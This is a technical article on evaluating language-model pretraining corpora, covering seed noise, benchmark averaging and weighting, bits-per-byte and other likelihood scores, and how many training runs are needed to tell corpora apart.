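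| Benchmark | C4 | OLMo3 | SmolLM3 | Marin | Best minus worst | Standard deviation between seeds (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 33.6 | 35.7 | 38.5 | **44.0** | 10.4 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | **42.2** | 35.0 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 37.6 | 39.8 | **57.4** | 56.0 | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 28.6 | 26.8 | **32.0** | 31.9 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

The gap between the best and worst corpora is about 40 times the variation between seeds on ARC-Easy, 24 times on HellaSwag, 15 times on LAMBADA and 5 times on OpenBookQA. By this measure, LAMBADA separates corpora better than OpenBookQA but less well than the other two. These ratios aren't comparable with the SNRs above because they come from four very different corpora and combine measurements from two model sizes.

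LAMBADA ranks the four corpora in the same order at 500 million parameters as at one billion. At 3 billion, C4 and OLMo3 swap places, but the cause may be the OLMo3 run more than the test. The 3B model trained on OLMo3 scored 33.7% on LAMBADA, lower than the 1B model trained on the same corpus, and it also did slightly worse on ARC-Easy.

The LAMBADA gaps of 6 to 14 points that Nezhurina and colleagues reported are also far larger than the standard deviation of about 1.4 points that Allen-Zhu's seeds suggest, so they probably don't come from chance. Their results and the four-corpus table both suggest that DCLM text is especially good for LAMBADA.

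There is much less evidence on smaller differences, and Kim and colleagues found LAMBADA accuracy too noisy to use. A control in the pre-pretraining study gives a rough measure of the noise. Before the main training, some models took 500 extra steps on ordinary text from the same corpus, which should make little difference. Across 12 combinations of corpus and model size, this changed LAMBADA scores by between −1.2 and +1.2 points, even after averaging six checkpoints. A one-point gap between two corpora could easily be chance.

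In the same study, preliminary training on the bracket language raised the LAMBADA accuracy of 3-billion-parameter models by 3.1, 3.3 and 2.8 points across three seeds. This shows that LAMBADA can detect a repeatable 3-point improvement, but it is only indirect evidence about corpora, since the models with and without the preliminary training then trained on the same corpus. At one billion parameters, with one run each, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.5 points on three corpora but fell by 0.9 points on OLMo3.

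Van der Wal and colleagues' models beat chance on LAMBADA at every size, but they all trained on the same corpus, so their scores don't show whether LAMBADA can rank corpora.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied the more general skill of predicting words in context. They trained models of 130 to 169 million parameters on one web corpus, using three architectures and six seeds per architecture, and compared the probabilities the models gave to words in ordinary sentences. From the 80th training step onwards, these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, both between seeds and between architectures.

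This consistency doesn't carry over directly to LAMBADA, where predicting a word requires the wider passage. In ordinary sentences, the few preceding words often give a good idea of what comes next. The correlation was also high between models with quite different designs, so it may be too insensitive to reveal differences between corpora. Michaelov and colleagues also analyze larger models, but they have only one seed per size at one billion parameters and above, so their analysis can't show how much LAMBADA scores vary between seeds in the models teams use to choose corpora.

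## Does averaging across tasks help?

Teams usually pick the corpus with the highest macro average, which is the mean score across several benchmarks, each counted equally. At one billion parameters, most of the averages that Heineman and colleagues tested ranked corpora better than a typical single benchmark but worse than the best single benchmarks.

### Why an average should be less noisy

Suppose corpus A truly beats corpus B by 1 point on each of nine tests, and noise gives each measured gap a standard deviation σ of 1 point. If the noise is independent across tests, the mean gap over K tests has a standard deviation of σ/√K, here 1/√9 = 0.33 points. The true mean gap is still 1 point, so averaging raises the ratio of gap to noise from 1 to 3.

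The noise is not always independent, because all nine scores come from the same trained model and a bad run can lower several at once. If the noise on any two tests has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the mean is

σ × √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K).

If the noise in each test score has a standard deviation of 1 point and the correlation between any two tests' noise is ρ = 0.3, the average of nine tests has a standard deviation of 0.61 points, compared with 0.33 if the noise were independent. Adding more tests with the same correlation cannot bring it below √0.3 ≈ 0.55 points.

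Noise between checkpoints seems to be nearly independent across tests. Over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the ten tests in the OLMES suite have standard deviations between 0.4% and 3.0% of the score. If their noise were independent, an average of nine of them should have a standard deviation of about 0.5%, and Heineman and colleagues measured 0.6%. Noise between seeds may be more correlated. In van der Wal and colleagues' experiments, for example, the two failed runs scored badly on all four tests that the models could do.

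The nine-task average also had a high SNR in that comparison, at 19.1, and among the individual OLMES tests only HellaSwag had a higher one. But the signal came from differences between finished models by different developers, and a stronger model tends to do better on every task, whereas changing the pretraining corpus often raises some scores and lowers others.

### Two ways an average can fail

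Including a test that can't tell the corpora apart adds noise and no signal to the average. Suppose one benchmark has a signal of 2 points and noise of 0.5, a ratio of 4. Another is near chance, with a signal of 0 and noise of 2. Their average has a signal of (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and noise of √(0.5² + 2²)/2 = 1.03, so the ratio falls to about 1. Even a second test as precise as the first raises the ratio only if its signal is above 0.83 points.

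Giving the noisy test less weight recovers most of the loss. Weighting each test by the inverse square of its noise gives the good test 16 times the weight of the bad one and brings the ratio back up to 3.9. Dropping the bad test is simpler. Ai2 did this for the evaluation suite in its report *Olmo 3* (2025). It removed BoolQ because models tended to swing between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. It also left CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's inputs and outputs, out of the code average because its noise would have overwhelmed the other tests.

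Averaging can also hide real differences even without noise, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. If corpus A leads corpus B by 2 points on two tests and trails by 4 on a third, the average gap is (2 + 2 − 4)/3 = 0. Extra seeds can't help, because they only reduce noise.

In *Programming Every Example*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model of about 0.75 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and another on FineWeb cleaned with ProX, their method for cleaning training text with small language models.

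| Test | FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb-ProX | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 58.7 | 55.7 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 30.3 | 27.7 | +2.6 |
| MMLU | 30.4 | 29.5 | +0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 31.8 | 31.0 | +0.8 |
| SciQ | 73.3 | 72.8 | +0.5 |
| PIQA | 67.7 | 68.8 | −1.1 |
| SocialIQA | 38.1 | 39.3 | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29.0 | 30.4 | −1.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50.4 | 52.2 | −1.8 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 44.2 | −2.2 |
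| **Average** | **45.2** | **45.2** | **0.0** |

FineWeb-Edu beats Zhou and colleagues' corpus on all five tests of school and exam knowledge and loses to it on all five tests of common sense. Several of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but ten chance gaps would rarely divide so neatly by subject. The same pattern appears in the comparisons of C4 with FineWeb-Edu, where the averages were also almost equal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two corpora perform similarly and prefer their own because it keeps 28.0% of FineWeb's tokens, compared with 8.6% for FineWeb-Edu. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but a team that cares most about science could prefer FineWeb-Edu based on the same results.

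Penedo and colleagues ran into this problem while building FineWeb. At one stage, their corpus matched RefinedWeb on their average score, but C4 still did better on HellaSwag. They then tested C4's filtering rules one by one, using HellaSwag scores to compare them.

Grouping similar tests makes cancellation less likely. The *Olmo 3* team collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open models and used a clustering algorithm to group tests that rank those models similarly. They then moved a few tests by hand so that every group had a single format, and ended with six groups, including science questions, other multiple-choice questions, maths and code. ARC and the science part of MMLU are in one group, and HellaSwag and LAMBADA are in another, so FineWeb-Edu's lead on ARC could not cancel its deficit on HellaSwag. However, the groups are based on scores from finished models of many sizes, and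 tests that rank those models similarly may still rank corpora differently at one billion parameters.

### How well do averages rank corpora at one billion parameters?

Heineman and colleagues calculated SNR and decision accuracy for several averages in the same way as for single tests, predicting the 1B ranking from 150-million-parameter models.

| Score | SNR at 1B | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
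| ARC-Easy alone | 21.0 | 93.0% |
| MMLU alone | 9.8 | 89.0% |
| Average of the OLMES and written-answer tasks | 11.2 | 89.0% |
| Average of 19 knowledge tasks | 13.7 | 79.0% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 10.0 | 77.0% |
| Average of nine OLMES tasks | 5.4 | 73.3% |

ARC-Easy ranks 42 more of the 300 pairs correctly than the average of 19 knowledge tasks, and 59 more than the nine-task average. The 30-task average has the first kind of failure because it includes maths tests that are far too hard for these models, most of them with decision accuracies of around 50% or lower. Heineman and colleagues recommend using individual tests with a high SNR when the average has a low SNR.

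The best single tests are easy to identify after the experiment, but a team that had picked one of the 19 knowledge tests at random beforehand would have had a median decision accuracy of 68.3%. The 19-task average is more accurate than 13 of the 19 tests. Averaging therefore protects a team from choosing a bad test, but it is less accurate than a test already known to be good.

The encouraging case is the average that combines OLMES and written-answer tasks. It reaches 89.0%, compared with 73.3% for the nine OLMES tasks alone and 63.3% for the written-answer tasks alone, so weak tests can evidently complement each other.

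Each row also concerns a different outcome. The 93.0% for ARC-Easy measures how well small models predict which corpus will win on ARC-Easy, not which corpus will be best overall. A team that wants a good all-round model may prefer a score that is less predictable but measures more of what the team wants.

The published figures may also underrate averages. At seven billion parameters, the 19-task average has a standard deviation between checkpoints of 4.9% of its score, while the individual knowledge tests listed beside it are all at 2.5% or less. An average can't have a higher relative standard deviation than its noisiest component. The most likely explanation is that some checkpoints lacked scores for some tests, so the average covered different tests at different checkpoints. Something similar may have happened with the DataDecide models. When Heineman and colleagues predicted the 1B ranking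 from 60-million-parameter models, averaging the last five checkpoints raised the 30-task average's decision accuracy from 62% to 77%, while no single test gained more than about 2 points.

### How much should each test count?

A simple mean of accuracies gives a point the same weight on every test, although guessing earns 50% on a two-option test and almost nothing on LAMBADA. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each test before averaging, with the formula for the share of answers a model knows, (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c is the chance level. Their main average, CORE, is the mean of the rescaled scores over 22 tests, and they report MMLU separately. Researchers still use CORE. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), for example, reports it along with an average over a fixed subset of 17 tasks.

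Rescaling changes how much each test counts in the average because it multiplies every gap by 1/(1 − c), where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. That factor is 1 for LAMBADA if guessing scores zero, 1.33 for a test with four options and 2 for a test with two. Suppose corpus A leads corpus B by 2 points on PIQA, which has two options, and trails it by 3 on LAMBADA. B's plain average over the two tests is half a point higher. After rescaling, A's lead on PIQA is 4 points and its average is half a point higher than B's.

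Rescaling multiplies the noise on a test by the same factor as the gap between corpora, so it doesn't change how well any single test separates them. In an average, though, it gives the most weight to two-option tests, which are among the weakest at 1B. PIQA, WinoGrande and BoolQ have SNRs of 4.2, 4.6 and 1.5 in the DataDecide results. Rescaling makes sense for stating how much a model knows, but it is unlikely to make comparisons between corpora more reliable.

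Smaller choices also affect the average:

- HellaSwag counts twice in CORE. As *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) notes, the 22 entries include it both with and without worked examples. *MoME* (2026) lists ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and LAMBADA once each. At 300 billion tokens, Nezhurina and colleagues' C4 model led their FineWeb-Edu model by 5 points on HellaSwag and trailed by 8 on ARC-Easy. If the HellaSwag gap were the same in both versions, it would outweigh the larger ARC-Easy gap.
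- Some teams replace negative scores with zero. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) does so because some models score slightly below chance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, C4 scored 23.4% on MMLU and FineWeb-Edu 25.9%, or −2.1 and +1.2 points after rescaling. Replacing the negative score with zero would shrink the gap from 3.3 points to 1.2. That may be an advantage here, since neither model shows much knowledge.
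- The tests in an average can differ between reports. The OpenEuroLLM average covers only 18 of the 22 tests because of an evaluation error, so it isn't directly comparable with a full CORE score.

Two sensible averages usually agree unless the corpora are close. Li and colleagues compared eight ways of filtering web pages at one billion parameters, reporting both CORE and a wider average of 53 tests. The two averages ranked 26 of the 28 pairs of filters in the same order, though the wider average includes CORE's tests, which makes agreement more likely. Among three tools that extract text from web pages, the top scorer differed between the averages. Trafilatura led Resiliparse by 24.5 to 24.1 on CORE, but Resiliparse led by 13.4 to 12.5 on the wider average. Li and colleagues treated the two tools as about equal and chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times faster.

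Weighting matters most for MMLU, because it contains 57 subjects. FineWeb's 2024 "early signal" suite has eight other tests, counting the two parts of ARC separately. MMLU makes up a ninth of the average if it counts as one test, but 57/65, or 88%, if every subject counts as a test. With the second weighting, the average is little more than an MMLU score.

Zhou and colleagues used the FineWeb suite, added SciQ and counted MMLU once, because MMLU scores were relatively unstable and they did not want one benchmark to dominate. The second reason is stronger, because the overall MMLU score moved smoothly in their results for a model trained on unfiltered web text, from 25.9% to 26.7%, 27.4% and 27.3% at four checkpoints. Scores on single subjects are much less stable, since a subject with 100 questions has a standard error of more than 4 points.

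### Choosing tests by how they behave in training

*GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another filtered web corpus, tested 1.4-billion-parameter models, typically trained on 35 billion tokens. It picked 11 tests using the FineWeb team's criteria, which were steady improvement, scores above chance and little variation between runs. The average accuracy on those tests rose during training. Accuracy on the tests it left out was fairly flat and varied more from run to run.

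*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb approach to other languages, turns the criteria into formulas. It measures steady improvement by the rank correlation between training step and score. To measure noise, it trains four models on unfiltered web text with different seeds and divides their mean score by the standard deviation.

None of these criteria requires a test to separate corpora. Under the FineWeb2 formula, a test on which every corpus scores 70% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points has a ratio of 350, even though it can't rank the corpora. The formula is good for excluding noisy tests, but a team also needs to know how far apart the corpora's scores are.

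### Does selecting subjects and questions overfit?

The same selection can be done within a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues added MMLU subjects one at a time in order of SNR and found 16 that together raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, the best six subtasks raised it by 5 points.

The researchers appear to have selected and tested the subjects on the same DataDecide models, so some of the gain may be luck. They limited this problem by ranking the subjects by SNR instead of decision accuracy, and by comparing the ranking with ten random orderings, which shows that small sets don't do better merely because they are small. But picking the highest point on the whole curve still benefits from chance. If decision accuracy varied randomly between cut-offs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten independent cut-offs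 would beat the average by about 2.3 points.

The only evidence from outside these models is that 10 of the 20 most error-prone MMLU subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest SNR. An overlap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 13.

A direct test would use 12 of the 25 corpora to choose the subjects, then measure decision accuracy on the 78 pairs formed by the other 13. Closely related corpora, such as the five versions of Dolma 1.7, would have to stay on the same side of the split, or the test would not be independent.

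Teams in the early-training competition selected individual questions. According to TII, Team Morai measured how much the probability of each correct answer rose between the first and last available checkpoints, averaged this increase over six models and kept the half of the questions with the largest average increase. The competition score rose from 0.72 to 0.801. Team Noor fitted a straight line to a confidence score for each question and kept the questions with a positive slope.

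Half of the competition score rewards smooth, rising curves, so removing questions whose curves don't rise is almost certain to improve the score. The organisers withheld some checkpoints to discourage overfitting, but these came from the same models, so questions that happened to suit those models would still look good. Morai's score for separating the web corpus from the scientific one rose from 0.4 to 0.6, which is more convincing because the filter did not select for that directly, though it is only one pair of corpora.

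This kind of filter also risks undervaluing new corpora. It keeps the questions that existing models learn from existing corpora, so if a new corpus taught something the older ones did not, the filter might already have removed the questions that would show it.

Filtering by text quality avoids this risk but worked less well. Team Shaikespear applied GneissWeb's quality rules to MMLU questions. The standard settings kept 14,925 of 15,858 questions and left the score almost unchanged. Strict settings kept only 6,180, and the overall score fell from 0.731 to 0.710, partly because the benchmark ranked the competition's model designs less consistently.

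*Olmo 3* guarded against overfitting by not running four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a maths set from DeepMind, until after the model's release. The 7-billion-parameter model beat OLMo 2 on all four, by 4 points on MMLU-Pro and by 7 to 14 points on the others. The gains therefore extended beyond the tests that guided development, although much besides the training text had changed between the two models.

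## Do likelihood scores separate corpora better than accuracy?

Unlike averaging and filtering, which change the set of questions, likelihood scores change how each question is scored. They use the probabilities the model gives to the answers, while accuracy records only whether the model ranks the right answer first. If the right answer rises from third place to second during training, likelihood scores register the improvement but accuracy stays the same. If the right answer is nearly tied for first, a tiny shift in probability can gain or lose a whole question, which is 0.2 points of accuracy on OpenBookQA, but it hardly changes likelihood scores.

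### Six scores for one question

This example uses the earlier question about the Earth's core, in cloze format, and three invented models trained on different corpora. The table gives the natural logarithm of the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | −3.6 | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| iron (correct) | −4.0 | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| magma | −3.2 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
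| quartz | −6.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 |

All three models answer magma. Iron ranks third for model A and second for model B. Model C's log probabilities are all exactly 1 higher than model A's, so it gives every answer, right or wrong, about 2.7 times the probability that model A does. That could happen if its corpus had more pages about rocks but no better explanations of the Earth's core.

Bits per byte measures how poorly the model predicts the text of the right answer, so lower is better. lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, a documentation page for EleutherAI's testing software, defines it as

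bits per byte = −ln P(correct answer) / (ln 2 × length of the answer in bytes).

Dividing by ln 2 converts the logarithm to bits. Each character of plain English takes one byte, so "iron" with its leading space has five bytes. For model A, 4.0 / 0.693 = 5.77 bits, and 5.77 / 5 = 1.15 bits per byte. A gap of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to 3 bits on a 30-character answer, so the model with the lower score gives that answer 2³ = 8 times the probability.

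Magnusson and colleagues tried four other likelihood scores, which the table computes for the same question, here without a correction for length.

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if iron is the most probable answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | formula above | 1.15 | 0.98 | **0.87** |
| Correct-answer probability | P(iron) | 1.8% | 3.3% | **5.0%** |
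| Total probability | sum over all four answers | 8.9% | 9.3% | **24.2%** |
| Normalised correct probability | P(iron) / total probability | 20.6% | **35.8%** | 20.6% |
| Margin | P(iron) − P(best wrong answer) | −2.2 points | **−1.2 points** | −6.1 points |

A model's benchmark score is the average over all the questions.

Every score except accuracy improves from model A to model B, though total probability hardly changes. Model C is no better than model A at telling iron from magma, but it ranks first on bits per byte, correct-answer probability and total probability. Of the likelihood scores, only normalised probability is the same for A and C. C ranks last on margin because its probabilities are all 2.7 times A's, which makes the gap between its wrong answer and the correct one 2.7 times as large.

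Margin is the likelihood score closest to accuracy. With the same length correction, a model gets a question right exactly when its margin is positive, so accuracy depends only on the margin's sign.

### Bits per byte in *Signal and Noise*

Heineman and colleagues rescored the DataDecide models with bits per byte. As in their accuracy-based results, they computed the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) on one-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy measures how well 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking at one billion parameters.

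| Benchmark | SNR, accuracy | SNR, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 2.1 | 24.2 | 65.7% | 82.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
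| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |

Likelihood scoring raises SNR on 27 of their 30 tests. The gain is largest on small, noisy tests such as OpenBookQA, where a few near-ties can move accuracy by a point. HellaSwag gains little, probably because accuracy on its 10,042 questions was already stable.

Decision accuracy goes up on 25 of the 30 tests and stays the same on two. It falls on CommonsenseQA, PIQA and BBH (a collection of harder reasoning problems). The researchers report an improvement on 90% of benchmarks, which matches the table only if the ties count as improvements.

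With bits per byte, SNR no longer identifies the tests that rank corpora well. Over DataDecide's ten tests, the correlation between SNR and decision accuracy falls from about 0.73 to about zero. BoolQ has the highest SNR of the ten and the lowest decision accuracy. This is probably because noise between checkpoints is now too small to cause many of the errors. The remaining errors would then come from differences between seeds and real changes in the order of corpora as models grow, and SNR measures neither.

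Averages gain less than single tests from the switch from accuracy to bits per byte. The nine-task average improves from 73.3% to 79.3%, and the average of 19 knowledge tests only from 79.0% to 80.0%. This may be partly because bits per byte has a very different scale on each test. The researchers' figures for a 13-billion-parameter model imply about 0.5 bits per byte on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on DROP, a reading test with short answers. DROP therefore strongly influences a plain average, but it ranks only 58.7% of pairs correctly by bits per byte.

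### What the small models are predicting

The percentages for accuracy and for bits per byte are almost certainly not directly comparable, because they have different targets. The accuracy column shows how well small models' accuracy predicts large models' accuracy, while the other shows how well small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte.

The study never says outright that it ranks the small and large models by the same score, but three things suggest it does. Its formula for decision accuracy applies a single score to both sizes. On Ai2's website, Heineman and colleagues describe decision accuracy as the proportion of models with the same ranking at both sizes. The maths tests provide the strongest evidence. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition-style problems, decision accuracy rises from 51% to 90% with bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues, working with the same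 25 corpora, found that answer probability predicted the *accuracy* ranking on two common maths tests little better than chance. Decision accuracy exceeded 80% only when they also ranked the target models by answer probability.

The 95.3% on HellaSwag means that the two model sizes rank the corpora in the same order by bits per byte on 286 of 300 pairs. It doesn't measure how often the corpus with the better bits per byte on a small model also has the higher HellaSwag accuracy. A score can give the same ranking at both sizes without being useful. For example, ranking corpora by average document length would give the same order in every experiment but would be no guide to quality.

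The result still helps to explain why 150-million-parameter models ranked corpora so poorly by HellaSwag accuracy. Either their accuracy scores were poor or the order of the corpora changes with model size. The order by bits per byte hardly changes between the two sizes, and even 60-million-parameter models, with about 0.3% of the target compute, order 92.4% of pairs correctly. Poor accuracy scores are therefore the more likely cause, provided that likelihood and accuracy reflect much the same differences between corpora.

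### Can likelihood predict accuracy?

DataDecide always ranked its target models by cloze accuracy and changed only the score it took from the smaller experiments, so its results are relevant to a team that will report accuracy.

On five of the ten tests, correct-answer probability and total probability were better predictors than accuracy when the models were small. On some tests, these two scores reached a level of decision accuracy early and stayed there, while accuracy, margin and normalised probability reached that level only as compute approached the target. On others, the scores were nearly indistinguishable. Likelihood scores predicted more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens.

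Near the target size, accuracy tends to overtake correct-answer and total probability. This happens over the last factor of ten in compute, which includes fully trained models of about 500 million parameters and more. Those two probability scores sometimes get worse as compute grows. Margin and normalised probability, which both take the wrong answers into account, behave like accuracy.

The formula from the comparison of benchmarks, decision accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π, shows how this can happen. Suppose likelihood has no noise, but the corpora's true likelihoods correlate with their true accuracies at only 0.8. Likelihood then ranks 79.5% of pairs correctly, whatever the size of the model. Accuracy measures the right quantity, but with noise. If the noise is as large as the true differences between corpora, measured accuracy correlates with true accuracy at 0.71 and ranks 75% of pairs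 correctly. If the noise is half as large, the correlation is 0.89 and the figure rises to 85%. In this example, likelihood is better only when accuracy is noisy enough.

The overlap between the 1B runs and the target average favours accuracy and may explain part of the reversal. It can't explain all of it, because the range where accuracy catches up also includes smaller models outside the target.

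Teams can use likelihood where accuracy gives no usable signal. On two code-writing tests, HumanEval and MBPP, switching to correct-answer probability at small model sizes improved predictions of the accuracy ranking from chance level to about 80%. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 describes a similar practice for experiments of up to one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The team identified which benchmarks give a usable signal at that scale and used substitute scores to make its decisions.

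### Knowledge or familiar wording?

Model C in the example has the best bits per byte only because it assigns a higher probability to every rock and metal. Magnusson and colleagues raise this possibility for total probability, which goes up when a model was trained on a lot of text about a test's subject, since the model then assigns a higher probability even to the wrong answers. Correct-answer probability and bits per byte have the same weakness.

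In Kim and colleagues' vocabulary measurements, FineWeb-Edu had an advantage over C4 of 0.46 bits per word on ARC-Easy. If that advantage carried over in full to every answer, then on a one-word, five-byte answer a model trained on FineWeb-Edu would score about 0.09 bits per byte better than one trained on C4, without getting any more questions right. The question also affects the probabilities, so the actual improvement could be smaller.

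BoolQ is probably an extreme case of the problem. The right answer is always "yes" or "no", so a model can lower its bits per byte by learning that one of these words should follow a question. Models could easily learn this better from some corpora than from others, which would explain BoolQ's high SNR.

Three teams in the early-training competition tested likelihood scores, with different results. TII reports that Team Shaikespear scored MMLU-Pro by the log-probability of the right answer divided by its length, which is bits per byte with a different sign and unit. The competition score fell from 0.75 with accuracy to 0.63. The team concluded that likelihood alone can reflect surface features of the text and that question length strongly affects it. But it also found that likelihood ordered short and long questions more consistently across MMLU and MMLU-Pro than accuracy did.

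That comparison is weaker evidence against likelihood than the two totals suggest. More than half of the drop comes from the component that measures separation between the science-rich and web corpora, which fell from 0.54 to 0.37. This component is an average difference in scores, and log-probability and accuracy have different units, so the two values aren't directly comparable. The rest of the drop comes mainly from signal quality, which fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Signal quality depends only on how steadily and smoothly the curve rises, so its fall does count against likelihood, which should have produced a smoother curve.

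Teams Morai and Noor instead subtracted a log-probability for the wrong answers from that of the right answer. Morai subtracted the average over the wrong answers, to separate models that know the science from models that merely write fluent scientific prose. Noor subtracted only the log-probability of the most probable wrong answer. On the Earth's core question, models A and C both score 0.27 by Morai's rule and −0.8 by Noor's, and model B scores higher on both. Working with logarithms thus removes the advantage model C gets from its familiarity with rocks.

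The teams' results don't establish that likelihood scores beat accuracy. Without its question filter, Morai's score reached 0.72 in the competition, slightly less than the 0.731 for ordinary cloze MMLU with accuracy, so the improvement came from the filter. Noor found its curves much smoother than accuracy curves, but it compared them on questions it had kept because a confidence score rose on them during training, which favours a confidence score over accuracy.

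### The dispute over perplexity

Allen-Zhu objects to likelihood on broader grounds. Researchers often compare model designs by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Allen-Zhu argues that this is an unreliable proxy for what models can do, because natural text mixes many skills. Designs such as Mamba, an alternative to the standard transformer, often reach lower perplexity early in training because they memorise quickly, yet they do badly at complex reasoning. Stopping training early and choosing the design with the lowest perplexity may therefore favour a grasp of surface patterns.

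This argument is about model designs and perplexity on general text, so it doesn't directly cover the likelihood of benchmark answers. Those answers are at least the same text for every model, and they relate to specific questions. But the danger is similar, since a model can learn how scientific text is phrased faster than it learns the science. The objection also isn't a reason to prefer accuracy at this size, because Allen-Zhu considers small accuracy gains here mostly noise and recommends artificial tasks that each test one skill.

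### How to read a gap in likelihood

A repeatable gap in bits per byte shows that training on one corpus makes the text of the right answers more predictable, but not that the model would choose those answers more often. Normalised probability or a log-probability margin helps to distinguish these two effects without running the model again, because the tester has already computed the probabilities of all the options.

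Suppose corpus A leads corpus B on OpenBookQA in bits per byte and log margin, but their accuracies are within a point of each other. The model probably learned more from A, because accuracy on only 500 questions is too coarse to contradict the other two scores. If A leads only in bits per byte, the difference may only reflect vocabulary. If A has better bits per byte but B has clearly higher accuracy in several runs, B is the better choice for a team that cares about answering questions.

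LAMBADA has no wrong options, so margins can't be computed. But its task is to predict a word, so likelihood is closer to the skill being tested than it is on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Kim and colleagues measured perplexities of 15.3 for C4 and 9.8 for DCLM, which means the right word was typically about 1.6 times as probable after training on DCLM. This difference is clear, but it could partly reflect how much novel-like prose each corpus contains. That possibility matters less to a team that wants a model for fiction than to one that wants a model that follows long passages of any kind.

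## How many runs does a comparison need, and what does a tie show?

If changing only the seed moves a score by about a point, a team can calculate how many models it must train on each corpus to distinguish a gap of a given size from seed variation. Few teams train that many, and most train only one, which makes it hard to show that one corpus is better and even harder to show that two are equally good.

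### From noise to a number of runs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a score across seeds, δ the true score gap between two corpora, and n the number of runs on each corpus. The gap between the two average scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

If the corpora are equally good, the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Researchers usually call a gap of that size significant. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard deviations would pass the threshold only half the time, because noise pushes it below as often as above. To pass 80% of the time, the usual target, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

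n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ / δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)².

With a standard deviation of 1 point, finding a 1-point gap takes about 16 runs per corpus, and a 2-point gap takes about 4. By Li and colleagues' figures, the 32 runs needed to find a 1-point gap between two corpora would take 7,680 H100 hours with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about twice as many as a single run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

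The same formula gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that a design would usually find. It is 4.0σ with one run per corpus and 2.3σ with three. The table uses the measured seed deviations closest to this setting, which are from models of three and seven billion parameters, so the noise at one billion may well be larger.

| Benchmark | Seed deviation | Detectable gap, 1 run each | Detectable gap, 3 runs each | Runs each for a 1-point gap |
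|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, cloze format | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| LAMBADA | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 11 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 16 |

If LAMBADA's deviation at one billion parameters is 1.4 points, as Allen-Zhu's eight seeds suggest, the 8 runs become 31.

These figures are optimistic for small experiments because they assume that the team already knows σ. A team that estimates σ from its own few runs needs a stricter threshold. Four runs per corpus would then detect a gap of 2σ only about 65% of the time, and reaching 80% takes six. With three runs per corpus, the detectable gap rises from 2.3σ to 3.1σ. A team comparing many corpora can avoid most of this increase by pooling its runs to estimate σ, provided the noise is similar on every corpus. DataDecide, for example, has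 three seeds on each of 25 corpora, so 75 runs contribute to one estimate. A team with only one run per corpus cannot estimate σ from its own runs and has to take a value from other experiments.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates how many runs a comparison needs in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It reports three training runs of one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model. Two scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 seeds per variant, and that a 3.2-point effect would need about 40. Noise is much smaller in pretraining at one billion parameters, but the paper's advice to repeat the baseline before comparing anything with it applies there too.

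### Picking a corpus takes fewer runs than proving it better

A team that has to choose a corpus needs a good chance of choosing the better one, not significance at the 5% level. With a true gap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the better corpus scores higher 76% of the time with one run each and 89% with three. If the gap is half a point, the better corpus scores higher 64% of the time with one run each, but choosing the wrong one loses only half a point.

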